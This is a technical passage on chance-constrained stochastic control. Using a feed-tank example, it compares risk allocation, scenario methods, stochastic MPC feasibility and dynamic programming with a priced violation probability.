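| 0.99 | €33,003 |

At a correlation of −0.99, the two shortages almost never occur together, so Boole's inequality is almost exact and the solution is the best possible split. It allows a risk of about 3% for the first material and 7% for the second, which costs more to guard against because its supply varies more. When the correlation is strongly positive, the shortages tend to coincide, and a single allowance of 10% covers most of both. Boole's inequality does not account for this overlap, but with only two limits the loss is small. Even at a correlation of 0.99, the equal split earns within 1.5% of the optimum.

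In risk allocation, each share must be at least as large as the corresponding violation probability, and the shares must add up to at most δ. Such shares exist exactly when the violation probabilities add up to at most δ. For the tank, that sum is the expected number of violating steps. Optimising the allocation is therefore the same as limiting that number to δ, which is the cautious substitute for a joint constraint described in the previous section.

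Cinquemani and colleagues also consider a method that treats all the limits together, requiring every limit to hold throughout the ellipsoid that contains the disturbances with probability 1 − δ. The conditions again have the form m(t) + z·s(t) ≤ 0.75, but with a different z. With many disturbances, this method is more conservative than adding up separate risks, because most of the probability of a high-dimensional Gaussian vector lies in a shell far from its mean, so the ellipsoid has to be large. For the tank's 16 inflows and δ = 0.1, z would be 4.85 instead of 2.73. From step 12 on, this would tighten each limit by more than 0.25, half the width of the permitted range, so no plan would satisfy the conditions.

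The equal split can also be very cautious. Cinquemani and colleagues tested it on a simulated chain of four masses and springs over five steps, with 70 one-sided limits on positions and forces. With δ = 0.1, they counted no violations in 1,000 runs.

### Optimising the joint probability itself

Li and colleagues keep the tank's joint constraint as it is. The probability in that constraint is a nonlinear function of the 16 outflows, so the search for the outflows is a nonlinear program. According to Geibel and Wysotzki, Li and colleagues solve it by sequential quadratic programming, which repeatedly builds a quadratic approximation of the problem around the current plan and moves to its solution. At each plan the solver needs the probability and its gradient, the rates at which the probability changes with each outflow.

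No simple formula exists for the probability that many correlated Gaussian variables all stay within limits, so the method estimates it by sampling. Li explains in his tutorial how to do better than counting the samples without a violation. If k is the number of limits that a run violates, then

P( no violation ) = 1 − Σᵢ P(Aᵢ) + E[ max(k − 1, 0) ]

The sum in the middle needs no sampling, since each P(Aᵢ) comes straight from the normal distribution. The simulation only has to estimate the last term, the average number of violations beyond the first. A further estimate uses the exact probabilities for pairs of limits, and the method combines all three with weights that minimise the variance. Li recommends Hammersley points, which cover the sample space more evenly than random ones, and cites an efficiency gain of up to a factor of 100. Boole's inequality omits the last term, so the size of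 that term is the error in the inequality. The error is large if a run that breaks one limit usually breaks several.

The gradient has a similar structure. Let zᵢ be the distance between the mean and limit i, in standard deviations, and let φ be the standard normal density. Then

∂P/∂zᵢ = φ(zᵢ) · P( all other limits hold | the level is exactly at limit i )

Moving the mean away from limit i changes the outcome only for runs that are right at that limit and satisfy all the others. Each earlier outflow changes zᵢ at a known rate of magnitude 0.1/s(t), so the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the outflows.

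Sampling makes these values slightly inaccurate, which can cause a solver designed for exact values to go wrong. *Probabilistic constraints via SQP solver* (Bremer, Henrion and Möller, 2014) treats Gaussian probabilities with low-precision data in a renewable energy application.

Sampling error matters less here than it would in a non-convex problem. Cinquemani and colleagues show that for affine limits, Gaussian disturbances and any fixed feedback rule, the plans that satisfy the joint constraint form a convex set, so every weighted average of two outflow plans that are safe enough is also safe enough. The objective function is convex too, so any locally optimal plan is globally optimal.

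The method can still fail if the required probability is unattainable, so Li and colleagues first calculate the highest probability that can be reached. They say the probability is highest when the mean stays at the centre of the permitted range, and that one simulation of that case gives the maximum. Geibel and Wysotzki quote a maximum of 0.999 for this method on the tank. The standard deviations alone make this figure plausible, since at step 16 a mean level of 0.5 is 3.6 standard deviations from either limit.

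With a fixed outflow plan, the tank absorbs all the uncertainty, so the operator knows the column's feed in advance. Li and colleagues therefore optimised the column separately, choosing its reflux and heating by deterministic methods. They also ran the resulting policies on a real pilot column.

### What each method costs on the tank

The published data are enough to calculate the cost under each treatment of the joint constraint for δ = 0.1. The first three rows of the table are new calculations from these data, and the last row is the cost that Geibel and Wysotzki report for the plan of Li and colleagues.

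| Treatment of the joint constraint | Cost | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split over 32 limits (z = 2.73) | 0.31 | about 0.7% |
| Best split under Boole's inequality | about 0.10 | about 5% |
| One high and one low event, 5% each (z = 1.645) | 0.042 | about 10.8% |
| Joint optimisation, published result | 0.0484 | at most 10% required |

Holding the outflow at 0.8 adds no penalty to the objective, but the mean level then reaches 0.74 at step 4, with a 30% risk of exceeding the limit.

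With the equal split, the mean level at step 4 may be at most 0.75 − 2.73 × 0.019, or about 0.697. The controller therefore has to release 0.43 more than the target outflow over the first four steps. The cost is a sum of squares, so it is lowest when this extra release is spread evenly, at 0.107 per step, which gives a cost of 0.046.

At step 14 the mean level must be at least 0.25 + 2.73 × 0.061, or about 0.418, but the constant plan reaches only 0.32. The controller therefore has to hold liquid back and make up for what it released earlier. It cannot start until step 7, because the upper limits bind until then. The outflow is about 0.62 in the remaining seven steps, which account for three quarters of the total cost of 0.31.

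The equal split has a high cost because only five of the 32 limits restrict this plan: the upper limits at steps 4 to 7 and the lower limit at step 14. The shares of the allowed risk assigned to the other 27 limits are almost entirely wasted. Optimising the shares shifts this wasted risk to the five limits and reduces the cost to about 0.10.

The second reason is that the remaining violations overlap. Under a fixed plan, the levels at steps 4 and 6 have a correlation of 0.987, so a run whose level is too high at step 4 is usually still too high at step 6. Boole's inequality adds the probabilities of these violations as if they never occurred in the same run, and no choice of shares can correct that. Even with the best split, only about 5% of runs would violate the limits, half of what the constraint allows.

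In the third row, the calculation accounts for the overlap by treating all violations of the upper limit as one event and all violations of the lower limit as another, and allows each a probability of 5%. The quantile is then 1.645 at every step. The mean level can be at most 0.718 at step 4 and must be at least 0.351 at step 14. The best plan releases 0.855 per step for four steps, about 0.775 for two and 0.740 for eight, then returns to 0.8 for the last two. Its objective value is 0.042.

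This shortcut does not guarantee that the constraint holds. Neighbouring levels are not perfectly correlated, so the risk of exceeding the upper limit at some step is about 5.8% instead of 5%, and the total risk is about 10.8%. Reducing the total to 10%, with slightly more of the risk at the lower limit, raises the cost to about 0.044. The published cost of 0.0484 is a tenth higher. The difference might come from sampling error or a detail of the original set-up, but not from a poor local optimum, because the problem is convex.

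For δ = 0.2, the published cost is 0.0123. The two-event shortcut gives 0.011, and the equal split gives 0.23, nearly 19 times the published cost.

### Feedback on past disturbances

All these plans have to allow for an uncertainty that grows from 0.005 at the first step to 0.069 at the last, because an open-loop controller never corrects an error. A controller that measures the level can work out each past inflow and adjust later outflows. Cinquemani and colleagues use affine disturbance feedback, in which each action is a planned value plus a weighted sum of the past disturbances:

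u(t) = v(t) + G(t,0)·w̃(0) + … + G(t,t−1)·w̃(t−1)

Here w̃ is a disturbance minus its mean. For the tank, the designer chooses 16 planned outflows v and 120 weights G. Setting all the weights to zero gives an open-loop plan.

A rule with a single weight g shows what feedback changes. At each step after the first, the controller adds a fraction g of the last inflow error to the planned outflow: u(t) = v(t) + g·w̃(t−1). With g = 1, the controller removes each inflow error one step after it arrives. Only the latest error affects the level at any time, so the level's standard deviation stays at 0.005 throughout the run.

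However, the feedback makes the outflow random. The expected cost is the squared deviation of the planned outflow from 0.8 plus the variance of the outflow, summed over the run. The variance contributes 15 × g² × 0.0025 in total. The table compares the results for three values of g, again calculated from the tank data. The plans for g = 0 and g = 0.5 use the two-event shortcut for δ = 0.1, and the plan for g = 1 keeps the planned outflow at 0.8 throughout.

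| Fraction passed on, g | Standard deviation at step 4 | Standard deviation at step 14 | Expected cost | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open loop) | 0.019 | 0.061 | 0.042 | about 10.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.012 | about 8% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.038 | about 2.3% |

With g = 0.5, the planned outflow needs to rise only to 0.825 for the first four steps and can then stay at 0.8. The objective is 0.012, most of which now comes from the variance of the outflow. With g = 1, the controller corrects more than this constraint requires. A rule with 120 free weights can do at least as well as the best of these controllers.

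Feedback also reduces the loss from crude tightening, because it shrinks the standard deviation s(t), and the loss from a large z is proportional to s(t). With g = 0.7, even the equal split over 32 limits has a cost of about 0.024, half the published cost of the jointly optimised open-loop plan. Boole's inequality guarantees that the equal split satisfies the joint constraint.

The form of the feedback rule matters for the computation. It might seem more natural to let the outflow depend on the level directly, by adding a multiple κ of the level's deviation from its mean. The effect of the first inflow error on the level would then be 0.1 after one step, 0.1·(1 − 0.1κ) after two and 0.1·(1 − 0.1κ)² after three. These powers of κ generally make the problem non-convex. With disturbance feedback, the effect of each inflow error is linear in the weights. For example, the first error still contributes

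0.1 · ( 1 − G(1,0) − … − G(t−1,0) )

to the level at step t. The standard deviation s(t) is then the length of a vector whose entries are linear in G, which is a convex function. For fixed shares δᵢ below one half, the conditions m(t) + z·s(t) ≤ 0.75 become second-order cone constraints, another standard type that solvers handle efficiently. Cinquemani and colleagues cite a proof that affine disturbance feedback can reproduce every affine rule based on the measured states, so the change of variables excludes none of them. A nonlinear rule might still perform better.

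Once the weights are variables, the exact joint constraint is no longer convex in general. The problem of optimising the shares and the weights together is not convex in general either, because it multiplies z by s(t). Cinquemani and colleagues leave the choice of shares open. A designer can alternate between optimising the weights with the shares fixed and adjusting the shares for the resulting rule, but this may not find the best combination.

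Feedback also transfers uncertainty from the state to the actions, which have their own limits. A Gaussian disturbance has no largest value, so no affine rule with non-zero weights is certain to keep the outflow within a hard limit. Cinquemani and colleagues therefore include the action limits in the chance constraint. The problem hardly matters for the tank, because with g = 1 the outflow leaves its range of 0.55 to 1.05 in about one run in 100,000.

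In the mass-spring example, the limits on the forces were tight and those on the positions were loose. The optimised policy then made little use of feedback and was essentially open-loop. When Cinquemani and colleagues replaced the separate limits with a single limit on the total size of movements and forces, the controller responded much more strongly to the disturbances.

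## Nonlinear dynamics, other noise and re-planning at every step

The Gaussian tightening m(t) + z·s(t) ≤ 0.75 requires the level to be a known value plus a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian disturbances with known means and covariances. With nonlinear dynamics, the level is no longer such a sum. With most non-Gaussian noise, the sum has no simple distribution. If the distribution is unknown, the designer cannot look up the quantile z. Control engineers handle each of these cases differently. Most also re-plan after every measurement, which causes further problems even in the linear Gaussian case.

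### Nonlinear dynamics

In the harder version of the feed tank, the concentration equation multiplies inflows by concentrations. The product of two Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so no normal quantile applies. The mean no longer follows the dynamics either, because the equation divides by the level y, and the average of 1/y is larger than 1 divided by the average of y. The spread of the concentration also depends on the level and therefore on the outflows, so the margins differ between plans and the designer can no longer calculate them in advance.

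One could compute the probabilities on a grid of states, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Shah, Tanner and Pahlajani (2012), in *Stochastic receding horizon control of nonlinear stochastic systems with probabilistic state constraints*, put the practical limit for such methods at three state variables. They plan a path as if there were no noise, keep it at least a distance R from every obstacle, and add a feedback controller that steers the noisy system from one point on the path to the next. In their simplest example, a robot moving in a plane, the push towards the next point grows without limit as the robot's distance from that point approaches R, so with probability 1 the robot never gets that far away. The guarantee requires that the actions be unlimited and that the noise enter through the same channels as the action. The tank meets neither condition,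 because its outflow has a fixed range and the random feed changes the concentration directly, while the outflow does not.

More recent methods try to recover some of the linear theory. *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) represents the nonlinear system by a larger linear model learned from data. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves safety with probability 1 − δ, but the proof needs a stronger assumption when the bound on the effect of the noise is looser.

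Simulation is more direct. The designer draws many disturbance sequences, runs the nonlinear equations on each and counts the violations. *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control* (Brüdigam, Gaßmann and colleagues, 2020) summarises the particle method, in which the planner may let only a set percentage of the simulated runs violate the limits. This works for any system one can simulate. But the optimiser fits the plan to these particular runs, so new runs may violate the limits more often.

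### Known noise that is not Gaussian

If one disturbance with a known distribution drives the level, the designer can use that distribution's quantile. If rainfall is exponentially distributed, for example, its standard deviation equals its mean, and a limit that it may exceed 5% of the time must be 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. With the Gaussian value of 1.645, rainfall would exceed the limit 7.1% of the time. With several disturbances, the designer needs the distribution of their weighted sum, which rarely has a formula.

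Ying, Löfberg and Hansson (2026), in *A characteristic function framework for chance constraint programming*, avoid the need for one. The characteristic function of a random variable X is

C(θ) = E[ exp(iθX) ]

where i is the imaginary unit. It determines the distribution completely, and it has a known formula for many distributions whose sums do not. For independent disturbances w₁, …, wₘ with weights g₁, …, gₘ, the characteristic function of the weighted sum is simply a product:

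C(θ) = C₁(g₁θ) · … · Cₘ(gₘθ)

A formula that Gil-Pelaez published in 1951 converts this back into a probability:

P( X ≤ x ) = 1/2 − (1/π) · ∫₀^∞ Im[ exp(−iθx) · C(θ) ] / θ dθ

Ying and colleagues evaluate the integral numerically. They obtain the gradient with respect to the plan from similar integrals and pass both to a standard nonlinear solver. The result has no sampling error, only the error of numerical integration.

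The method is especially useful for mixtures, in which each disturbance comes from one of several modes, such as a wet or a dry day. If 16 independent disturbances have two modes each, their sum is a mixture of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 distributions, but the product formula needs only 32 characteristic functions, one for each mode of each disturbance.

Ying and colleagues tested the method by controlling the levels of three connected lakes under exponentially distributed rainfall. Each limit had to hold with at least 95% probability. The levels stayed within their limits, but a single simulated day cannot show whether the violation rate is below 5%, so the example mainly demonstrates the computation. The method requires known linear dynamics, known distributions and independent disturbances. It treats each limit separately, so a joint constraint still needs Boole's inequality or a better method.

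### Only the mean and variance are known

Without a distribution, the designer can require the constraint to hold for every distribution that fits what is known. This is a distributionally robust constraint, and the set of distributions is the ambiguity set. Suppose only the mean m and standard deviation s of the level are known. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, states that for any distribution and any t > 0

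P( y − m ≥ t ) ≤ s² / (s² + t²)

*Robust Chance Constrained Complex Zero-Sum Games* (2026) derives the constraint from this by requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ and solving for t. For the tank's upper limit, the result is

m + s · √( (1 − δ)/δ ) ≤ 0.75

This has the same form as Gaussian tightening, with a larger factor in place of z.

| Allowed risk | Gaussian quantile | Factor for any distribution |
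|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 1.645 | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.95 |
| 0.31% | 2.73 | 17.9 |

This factor is larger than the Gaussian one at every risk level, as *Chance-constrained allocation of UFLS candidate feeders under high penetration of distributed generation* (2022) notes in a study of emergency disconnection in power grids. The gap widens quickly as δ falls, because the Gaussian tail shrinks much faster than the mean and variance alone can guarantee. No smaller factor would work for every distribution with the same mean and variance. In the worst case, the level takes only two values. It lies √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations above the mean with probability δ, and slightly below the mean otherwise. Few real inflows behave like this. For the exponential rainfall above, the 5% factor of 4.36 would give an actual risk of about 0.5%.

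The required margin is too large for the open-loop tank. An equal split of δ = 0.1 over 32 limits gives the factor 17.9, so at step 16, where s is 0.069, the margin would be 1.2, but the permitted range is 0.5 wide. Other splits don't help, because even if the mean level could stay at 0.5 throughout, the worst-case risks of the 16 steps would add up to 48%, well above the permitted 10%. With feedback that passes on each inflow error one step later, s is 0.005 and the margin falls to 0.09, so the mean level can lie anywhere from 0.34 to 0.66.

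Some of the conservatism comes from treating the upper and lower limits separately. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact condition for a two-sided limit as second-order cone constraints. With δ = 0.1 and the mean in the middle of the range, this condition requires each limit to be at least 3.16 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 4.36 when each side gets half the risk. At the tank's last step, these distances are 0.217 and 0.299. A mean level of 0.5 is 0.25 from each limit, so only the exact condition accepts it.

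The mean and variance are themselves usually estimates. Sun, Cescon and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets*, allow for errors in both. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution whose mean and covariance lie within a radius ρ of the estimates. For a single disturbance, the distance is

√( (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² )

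The constraint then needs an extra margin of ρ(t)/√δ, where ρ(t) is the radius accumulated by step t. If the tank's inflows were independent and the designer allowed for an error of 0.01 in their mean, the radius for the level would grow by 0.001 per step under an open-loop plan. With δ = 0.1, the extra margin would be about 0.05 after 16 steps.

Sun and colleagues constrain the conditional value-at-risk, which also controls how large the violations are. When the moments are known exactly, this requires no larger safety margin than a chance constraint, since the worst-case factor is the same √((1 − δ)/δ). They tested the controller on a simulated quadrotor that flies into the corner between a wall and the floor while wind pushes it towards both. A controller that treated the estimated moments as exact exceeded the risk limit in some cases, and theirs never did. The designer still has to choose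 the radius, and the proof assumes that disturbances are independent over time, which excludes the tank's correlated inflows.

### Samples in place of a distribution

The scenario approach does not require knowing the distribution of the disturbances or its moments. The designer collects N independent samples of the disturbances, called scenarios, and looks for the plan that minimizes the objective while satisfying the limits in all of them. For the tank, one scenario is a complete sequence of 16 inflows, which can be taken from records. Inflows within a sequence may be correlated in any way, but the sequences must be independent of one another and come from the same distribution as future runs.

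A plan that works for the N samples may still fail on the next run, and N has to be large enough to make this unlikely. Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, state the standard bound:

N ≥ (2/δ) · ( ln(1/β) + d )

Here N is the number of samples instead of time steps, d is the number of decision variables, and β is a confidence parameter, unrelated to the cost budgets of a CMDP. The tank has 16 outflows, so d = 16. With δ = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 20 × (13.82 + 16) = 596.3, so the designer needs 597 samples. A plant that completes one run a day would need about 20 months of records.

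The guarantee involves two probabilities because the 597 samples are random, as is the noise the plan will face. The samples might all happen to be mild. The parameter β limits the probability of drawing samples that lead to a plan with a violation probability above δ, so with confidence 1 − β, the plan's violation probability is at most δ. If a million engineers each drew their own 597 samples and computed a plan, on average at most one of the plans would have a violation probability above 10%. Reducing β to 10⁻¹² raises N only to 873, whereas reducing δ to 0.01 raises it to 5,964.

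The bound requires both the cost and the set of plans that satisfy the limits in any given scenario to be convex in the decision variables. The simple tank qualifies because, for a fixed inflow sequence, every level is a linear function of the outflows. The bound covers all 32 limits jointly, so the method doesn't need Boole's inequality.

Convexity limits how many samples determine the plan. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) traces this limit to Helly's theorem, a result about intersections of convex sets. A support sample is one whose removal would improve the solution, and a convex problem has at most d of them, here 16. If the designer draws a 598th sample and solves the problem again, the new sample is as likely as any other to be a support sample, so the probability that it is one is at most 16/598, or 2.7%. If it is not, the plan from the first 597 samples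 already satisfies the constraint it imposes. Averaged over all possible draws, that plan's violation probability is therefore at most 2.7%.

Scenario theory also describes how the violation probability varies around this average, as *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) explains. The resulting condition requires a binomial variable with N trials and success probability δ to be below d with probability at most β. For the tank, 413 samples meet this condition. The logarithmic formula is convenient but overestimates the number of samples needed.

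In non-convex problems, there is no such limit on the number of support samples before the solution is known. These problems include the tank with concentration limits and the version in which Geibel and Wysotzki restrict the outflow to 21 discrete values.

On the simple tank, the method is safe but its plan has a high cost. In a typical draw, the most extreme of 597 Gaussian levels at a given step lies about 3.05 standard deviations from the mean. The scenario plan therefore resembles a tightened plan with z = 3.05, whose cost is about 0.45, compared with 0.31 for the equal split and 0.0484 for joint optimisation. If five limits restrict the plan, as in the equal split, the average violation probability is at most 5/598, or 0.8%. The sample size allows for 16 support samples and a very unlucky draw, but here there are fewer support samples and the draw is typical.

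*The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to recover some performance. The designer draws more samples than necessary, solves the problem, and discards some of the samples that restrict the plan most. The theory gives the sample size needed for the guarantee to hold despite the discarded samples.

Affine disturbance feedback is another option. It gives the tank problem 136 decision variables and raises the bound to 2,997 samples, but the scenario problem stays convex, unlike the exact joint constraint with variable weights.

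Planning with samples still requires a model to compute the level that a given inflow sequence and outflow plan would produce.

| Method | Knowledge of the disturbances | Knowledge of the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic functions | Distribution of each | Linear equations |
| Distributionally robust tightening | Mean and covariance, possibly with errors | Linear equations |
| Scenario approach | Independent samples | Equations that give a convex problem |
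| Particle method | Samples | Equations or a simulator |

Zieglmeier and colleagues also replace the equations with data. For a linear system without noise, every possible trajectory is a weighted sum of segments from one recorded trajectory, provided the recorded actions were varied enough. Their planner chooses the weights directly, without estimating A and B. It then adds samples of its own past prediction errors to the predicted outputs and requires the limits to hold for every sample. In simulations of a Boeing 747 and of two connected tanks, this greatly reduced violations compared with the same planner without samples. Their model is limited to disturbances that affect only the measured output, so these do not accumulate from step to step as the inflow errors do in the feed tank.

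### Re-planning at every step

Model predictive control (MPC) plans over a finite horizon, applies only the first action, measures the new state and plans again. With chance constraints in the plan, the method is called stochastic MPC. In the tank example, the controller would plan 16 outflows, apply one, measure the level and plan the remaining 15. Re-planning from each measurement gives the controller feedback even if every plan is open-loop.

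However, a constraint that holds in each plan may not hold for the whole run. Each plan limits only the risk from the current state onwards, so after a safe step the next plan can use the full δ again, although the run has already been exposed to some risk. In the extreme case, every plan places its entire 10% on the next step. The probability of 16 safe steps is then 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, so the risk for the run is about 81% even though no plan exceeded its 10% limit.

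Schildbach and colleagues report the opposite error in earlier scenario-based controllers, which violated their limits far less often than permitted. They instead limit the expected share of time steps with a violation, and use the structure of the MPC problem to reduce the number of samples. This requirement suits their examples of room temperatures in a building and fatigue in wind turbine blades, where occasional violations do little harm. It is too loose for a tank that must not overflow, because with δ = 0.1 it would allow an average of 1.6 violating steps in every 16-step run.

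A more immediate difficulty is that the next planning problem may have no solution. Suppose the tank's level reaches 0.73 at step 3. Even with the outlet at its maximum of 1.05, an average inflow of 1.5 would raise the level to 0.775. No allowed outflow keeps the next level below 0.75 with 90% probability, so the optimiser returns no plan when the operator most needs one. A level of 0.73 is very unlikely under any sensible plan, but Gaussian inflows can produce it.

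An MPC scheme is recursively feasible if a solution at the first step guarantees one at every later step. Without disturbances, the proof is simple. The controller can reuse the previous plan by dropping the action just applied and adding one at the end. The old plan ended in a terminal set, where a known feedback rule can keep the state indefinitely, so that rule can supply the added action. A disturbance breaks this argument because the system is no longer in the state predicted in the old plan.

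One remedy is to assume bounded disturbances. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) states that recursive feasibility is generally unattainable when disturbances are unbounded. Even with a bound, the next plan may be infeasible, because a chance constraint lets the current plan fail for some of the possible disturbances. The paper therefore adds constraints to keep the next plan feasible.

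Brüdigam and colleagues instead drop the fixed δ. Their controller first finds the actions that minimise the probability of a violation at the next step, then chooses the best of these for its other objectives. A solution always exists, and if no action is safe enough, the controller takes the safest. The approach relies on bounded noise, which usually leaves many actions with zero risk. With Gaussian noise some risk always remains, so for the tank a single outflow would minimise it and the operating cost would never influence the decision.

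A third group of methods plans from a state other than the measured one. Sun and colleagues split the state into a nominal part z(t), which the planner controls, and an error e(t), which contains the disturbances:

x(t) = z(t) + e(t)

A fixed feedback rule reduces the error. The error's spread at each step does not depend on the plan, so the designer can calculate all the margins in advance. The planner applies the tightened limits to z(t) and never resets z(t) to the measured state, which enters only the feedback rule and the cost function. Since no disturbance affects z(t), the old plan remains feasible and the usual proof applies. The real state also satisfies each constraint with probability at least 1 − δ at every step, where the probability is judged from the start of the run.

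*Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) uses the same technique for joint constraints over the whole run and computes the margins from samples. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) proves recursive feasibility and closed-loop constraint satisfaction when the constraints limit other risk measures. Tan and colleagues start from the measured state when the resulting optimization problem has a solution, and from the earlier prediction when it does not.

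### The argument about flat tires

Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, object to planning from a fictitious state. They argue that a guarantee computed at the start of a run means nothing after an unlikely disturbance has pushed the system far from its nominal state, just as a low probability of a flat tire at the start of a trip doesn't help a driver who now has one to fix. They add that these schemes are inconsistent, because they would declare the problem infeasible if the system started in such a state, yet they accept the same state later in the run by planning from a different one.

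The dispute is about which probability the constraint limits. A guarantee from the start of the run is an average over all runs, so it can hold at 90% even if one run in ten reaches a state from which violation is certain, as long as the other nine are safe. An ordinary chance constraint requires only this guarantee, so the schemes that Fiacchini and colleagues criticise do meet their specification. But an operator who sees a level of 0.74 wants to know the risk from there, which the original guarantee does not provide.

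Fiacchini and colleagues therefore start every plan from the measured state. If no plan from that state can meet the limits, the planner enlarges them by the smallest factor that allows one, using a heavy penalty to keep the factor close to 1. They prove that, under certain conditions on the system, the expected factor returns to 1 over time. The method requires the linear dynamics and the noise covariance, but not necessarily the noise distribution. For two state variables and δ = 0.1, its safety margin has a radius of 2.15 for Gaussian noise and 4.47 for an arbitrary distribution.

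They tested it on an object whose acceleration the controller sets, with limits on position, velocity and acceleration. They compared it with a scheme that falls back on the predicted state when the measured one is infeasible. From a starting point well inside the limits, the average costs over 1,000 runs were almost equal, at 2,951 and 2,956. From a point near the edge of the feasible region, the costs were 8,584 for the new method and 11,085 for the older one. Part of that advantage may come from the new controller having no limit on its first action in this comparison.

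A harder start, from which the older scheme had no solution, shows how much that rule matters. Without a limit on the first action, the new controller brought the state within its approximated limits after one step, but exceeded the acceleration limit. With a strict limit on the first action, the state remained outside those limits for the first four steps in all 1,000 runs, and the average cost rose from 9,999 to 15,460. Enlarging the limits always produces a plan, but it doesn't change the real limits. That is acceptable for a comfort range or a speed target, but if the tank overflows at 0.75, a plan that respects a limit of 0.80 can still spill the liquid.

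## Solving the constrained decision process by dynamic programming

The methods described so far restrict the controller to a fixed plan or a linear feedback rule, or replace the joint constraint with a stricter one. Dynamic programming avoids both if the designer knows the transition probabilities and the system has few enough states. Schmid and colleagues use it to find the optimal policy among all policies that satisfy a joint chance constraint over a finite horizon. Their procedure works with nonlinear dynamics, non-Gaussian noise and a safe set of any shape, because it uses only the distribution of the next state for each state and action.

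### Pricing a violation and working backwards

The designer first adds the flag ξ to the state, which is 1 as long as every state so far has been safe. The constraint then moves into the objective at a price λ per unit of violation probability:

minimise over π: E[ total cost ] + λ · ( P(violation) − δ )

For a fixed λ, the term λδ is a constant. What remains is an ordinary MDP in which a run that has violated the limits pays λ at the end. Dynamic programming solves it from the last step to the first. Let J(t, x, ξ) be the lowest expected cost from step t onwards, including the price of a violation:

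J(N, x, ξ) = q(x) + λ · (1 − ξ)

J(t, x, ξ) = min over u: c(x, u) + E[ J(t+1, x′, ξ′) ]

Here x′ is the next state, and ξ′ equals ξ if x′ is safe and 0 otherwise. The policy selects the minimising action for each step, state and flag. Once ξ is 0, the controller follows the policy that minimises cost without any safety requirement. Schmid and colleagues compute the ξ = 0 part once and repeat the recursion only for ξ = 1, which can occur only inside the safe set.

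The remaining task is to find the right λ. A higher price never leads to a riskier policy. To see this, let policy 1 be optimal at λ₁ and policy 2 at a higher price λ₂, with operating costs C₁ and C₂ and violation probabilities r₁ and r₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own price:

C₁ + λ₁r₁ ≤ C₂ + λ₁r₂

C₂ + λ₂r₂ ≤ C₁ + λ₂r₁

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(r₂ − r₁) ≤ 0, so r₂ is at most r₁. The designer can therefore find λ by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval that contains it.

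Two other backward recursions deal with the easy cases and supply the starting interval. One ignores safety and finds the cheapest policy. If its risk is already at most δ, the problem is solved. The other ignores cost and finds the safest policy, and if even that one exceeds δ, no policy satisfies the constraint. Otherwise the search runs from λ = 0 up to

λ_max = (C_safest − C_cheapest) / (δ − r_safest)

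With this penalty on risk, any policy with a risk above δ would add more in penalty than it could save in operating cost compared with the safest policy, so the optimal policy has a risk of at most δ.

At each bisection step, the designer runs the recursion for the midpoint of the interval and calculates the risk of the resulting policy. If the risk is at most δ, the midpoint becomes the new upper end, and otherwise it becomes the new lower end. The search finishes with two policies. The one from the lower end has a risk r_low that is too high, and the one from the upper end has a risk r_high that may be lower than necessary. The controller draws one of them at random before the run starts and keeps it until the end. It picks the safer one with probability

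p = (r_low − δ) / (r_low − r_high)

which makes the overall risk exactly δ. After M halvings, the expected cost of this mixed policy exceeds the optimum by at most λ_max / (4 · 2ᴹ). In one of their examples, Schmid and colleagues needed 20 halvings to bring the guaranteed error below 10⁻⁶.

### Why the last step mixes two policies

Suppose a controller chooses once between two actions. The safe action costs 10 and never fails, while the risky action costs nothing and fails with probability 0.2. If the failure probability can be at most δ = 0.1, a deterministic controller has to take the safe action, at a cost of 10. A controller that picks each action with probability 0.5 has a failure probability of exactly 0.1 and an expected cost of 5.

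No multiplier λ can produce this result on its own. The penalized cost is 10 for the safe action and 0.2λ for the free one, so the recursion returns the free action when λ < 50 and the safe action when λ > 50. At λ = 50 the two tie, but neither has a risk of 0.1, so the designer has to mix them.

Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its risk on the horizontal axis and its operating cost on the vertical axis. A mixture of two policies lies on the straight line between their points. Minimising cost plus λ times risk finds only points on the lower edge of the region these lines fill. For example, suppose there is a third action that costs 6 and fails with probability 0.1. It is the best deterministic choice, but no λ makes it optimal. At λ = 50 its priced cost is 11, compared with 10 for the others. The coin toss has the same risk and a lower cost. If the third action cost 4 instead,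 it would be optimal for every λ between 40 and 60, and the controller would not need to mix. With a single constraint, mixing two policies is always enough, because every point on the lower edge lies on a line between two corners.

The same example illustrates duality. For each λ, the lowest value of the cost plus λ times the failure probability, minus λδ, is a lower bound on the cost of any policy that satisfies the constraint. Here the bound is 0.1λ up to λ = 50 and 10 − 0.1λ beyond. Its highest value is 5, which equals the cost of the coin toss. Strong duality means that the highest bound equals the lowest cost achievable under the constraint. Schmid and colleagues prove that it holds for joint chance constraints if the controller may mix policies. If only deterministic policies are allowed, the lowest achievable cost is 10, which is 5 above the highest bound.

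If the same decision comes up twice in a run, with δ = 0.1 for the whole run, the flag begins to matter. Taking the free action first and the safe action second costs 8 on average, because a controller that has already failed no longer pays for safety. The opposite order costs 10, although both have a risk of 0.2. Two safe actions cost 20 with no risk, and two free actions cost nothing with a risk of 0.36. The bisection starts with λ_max = 20/0.1 = 200:

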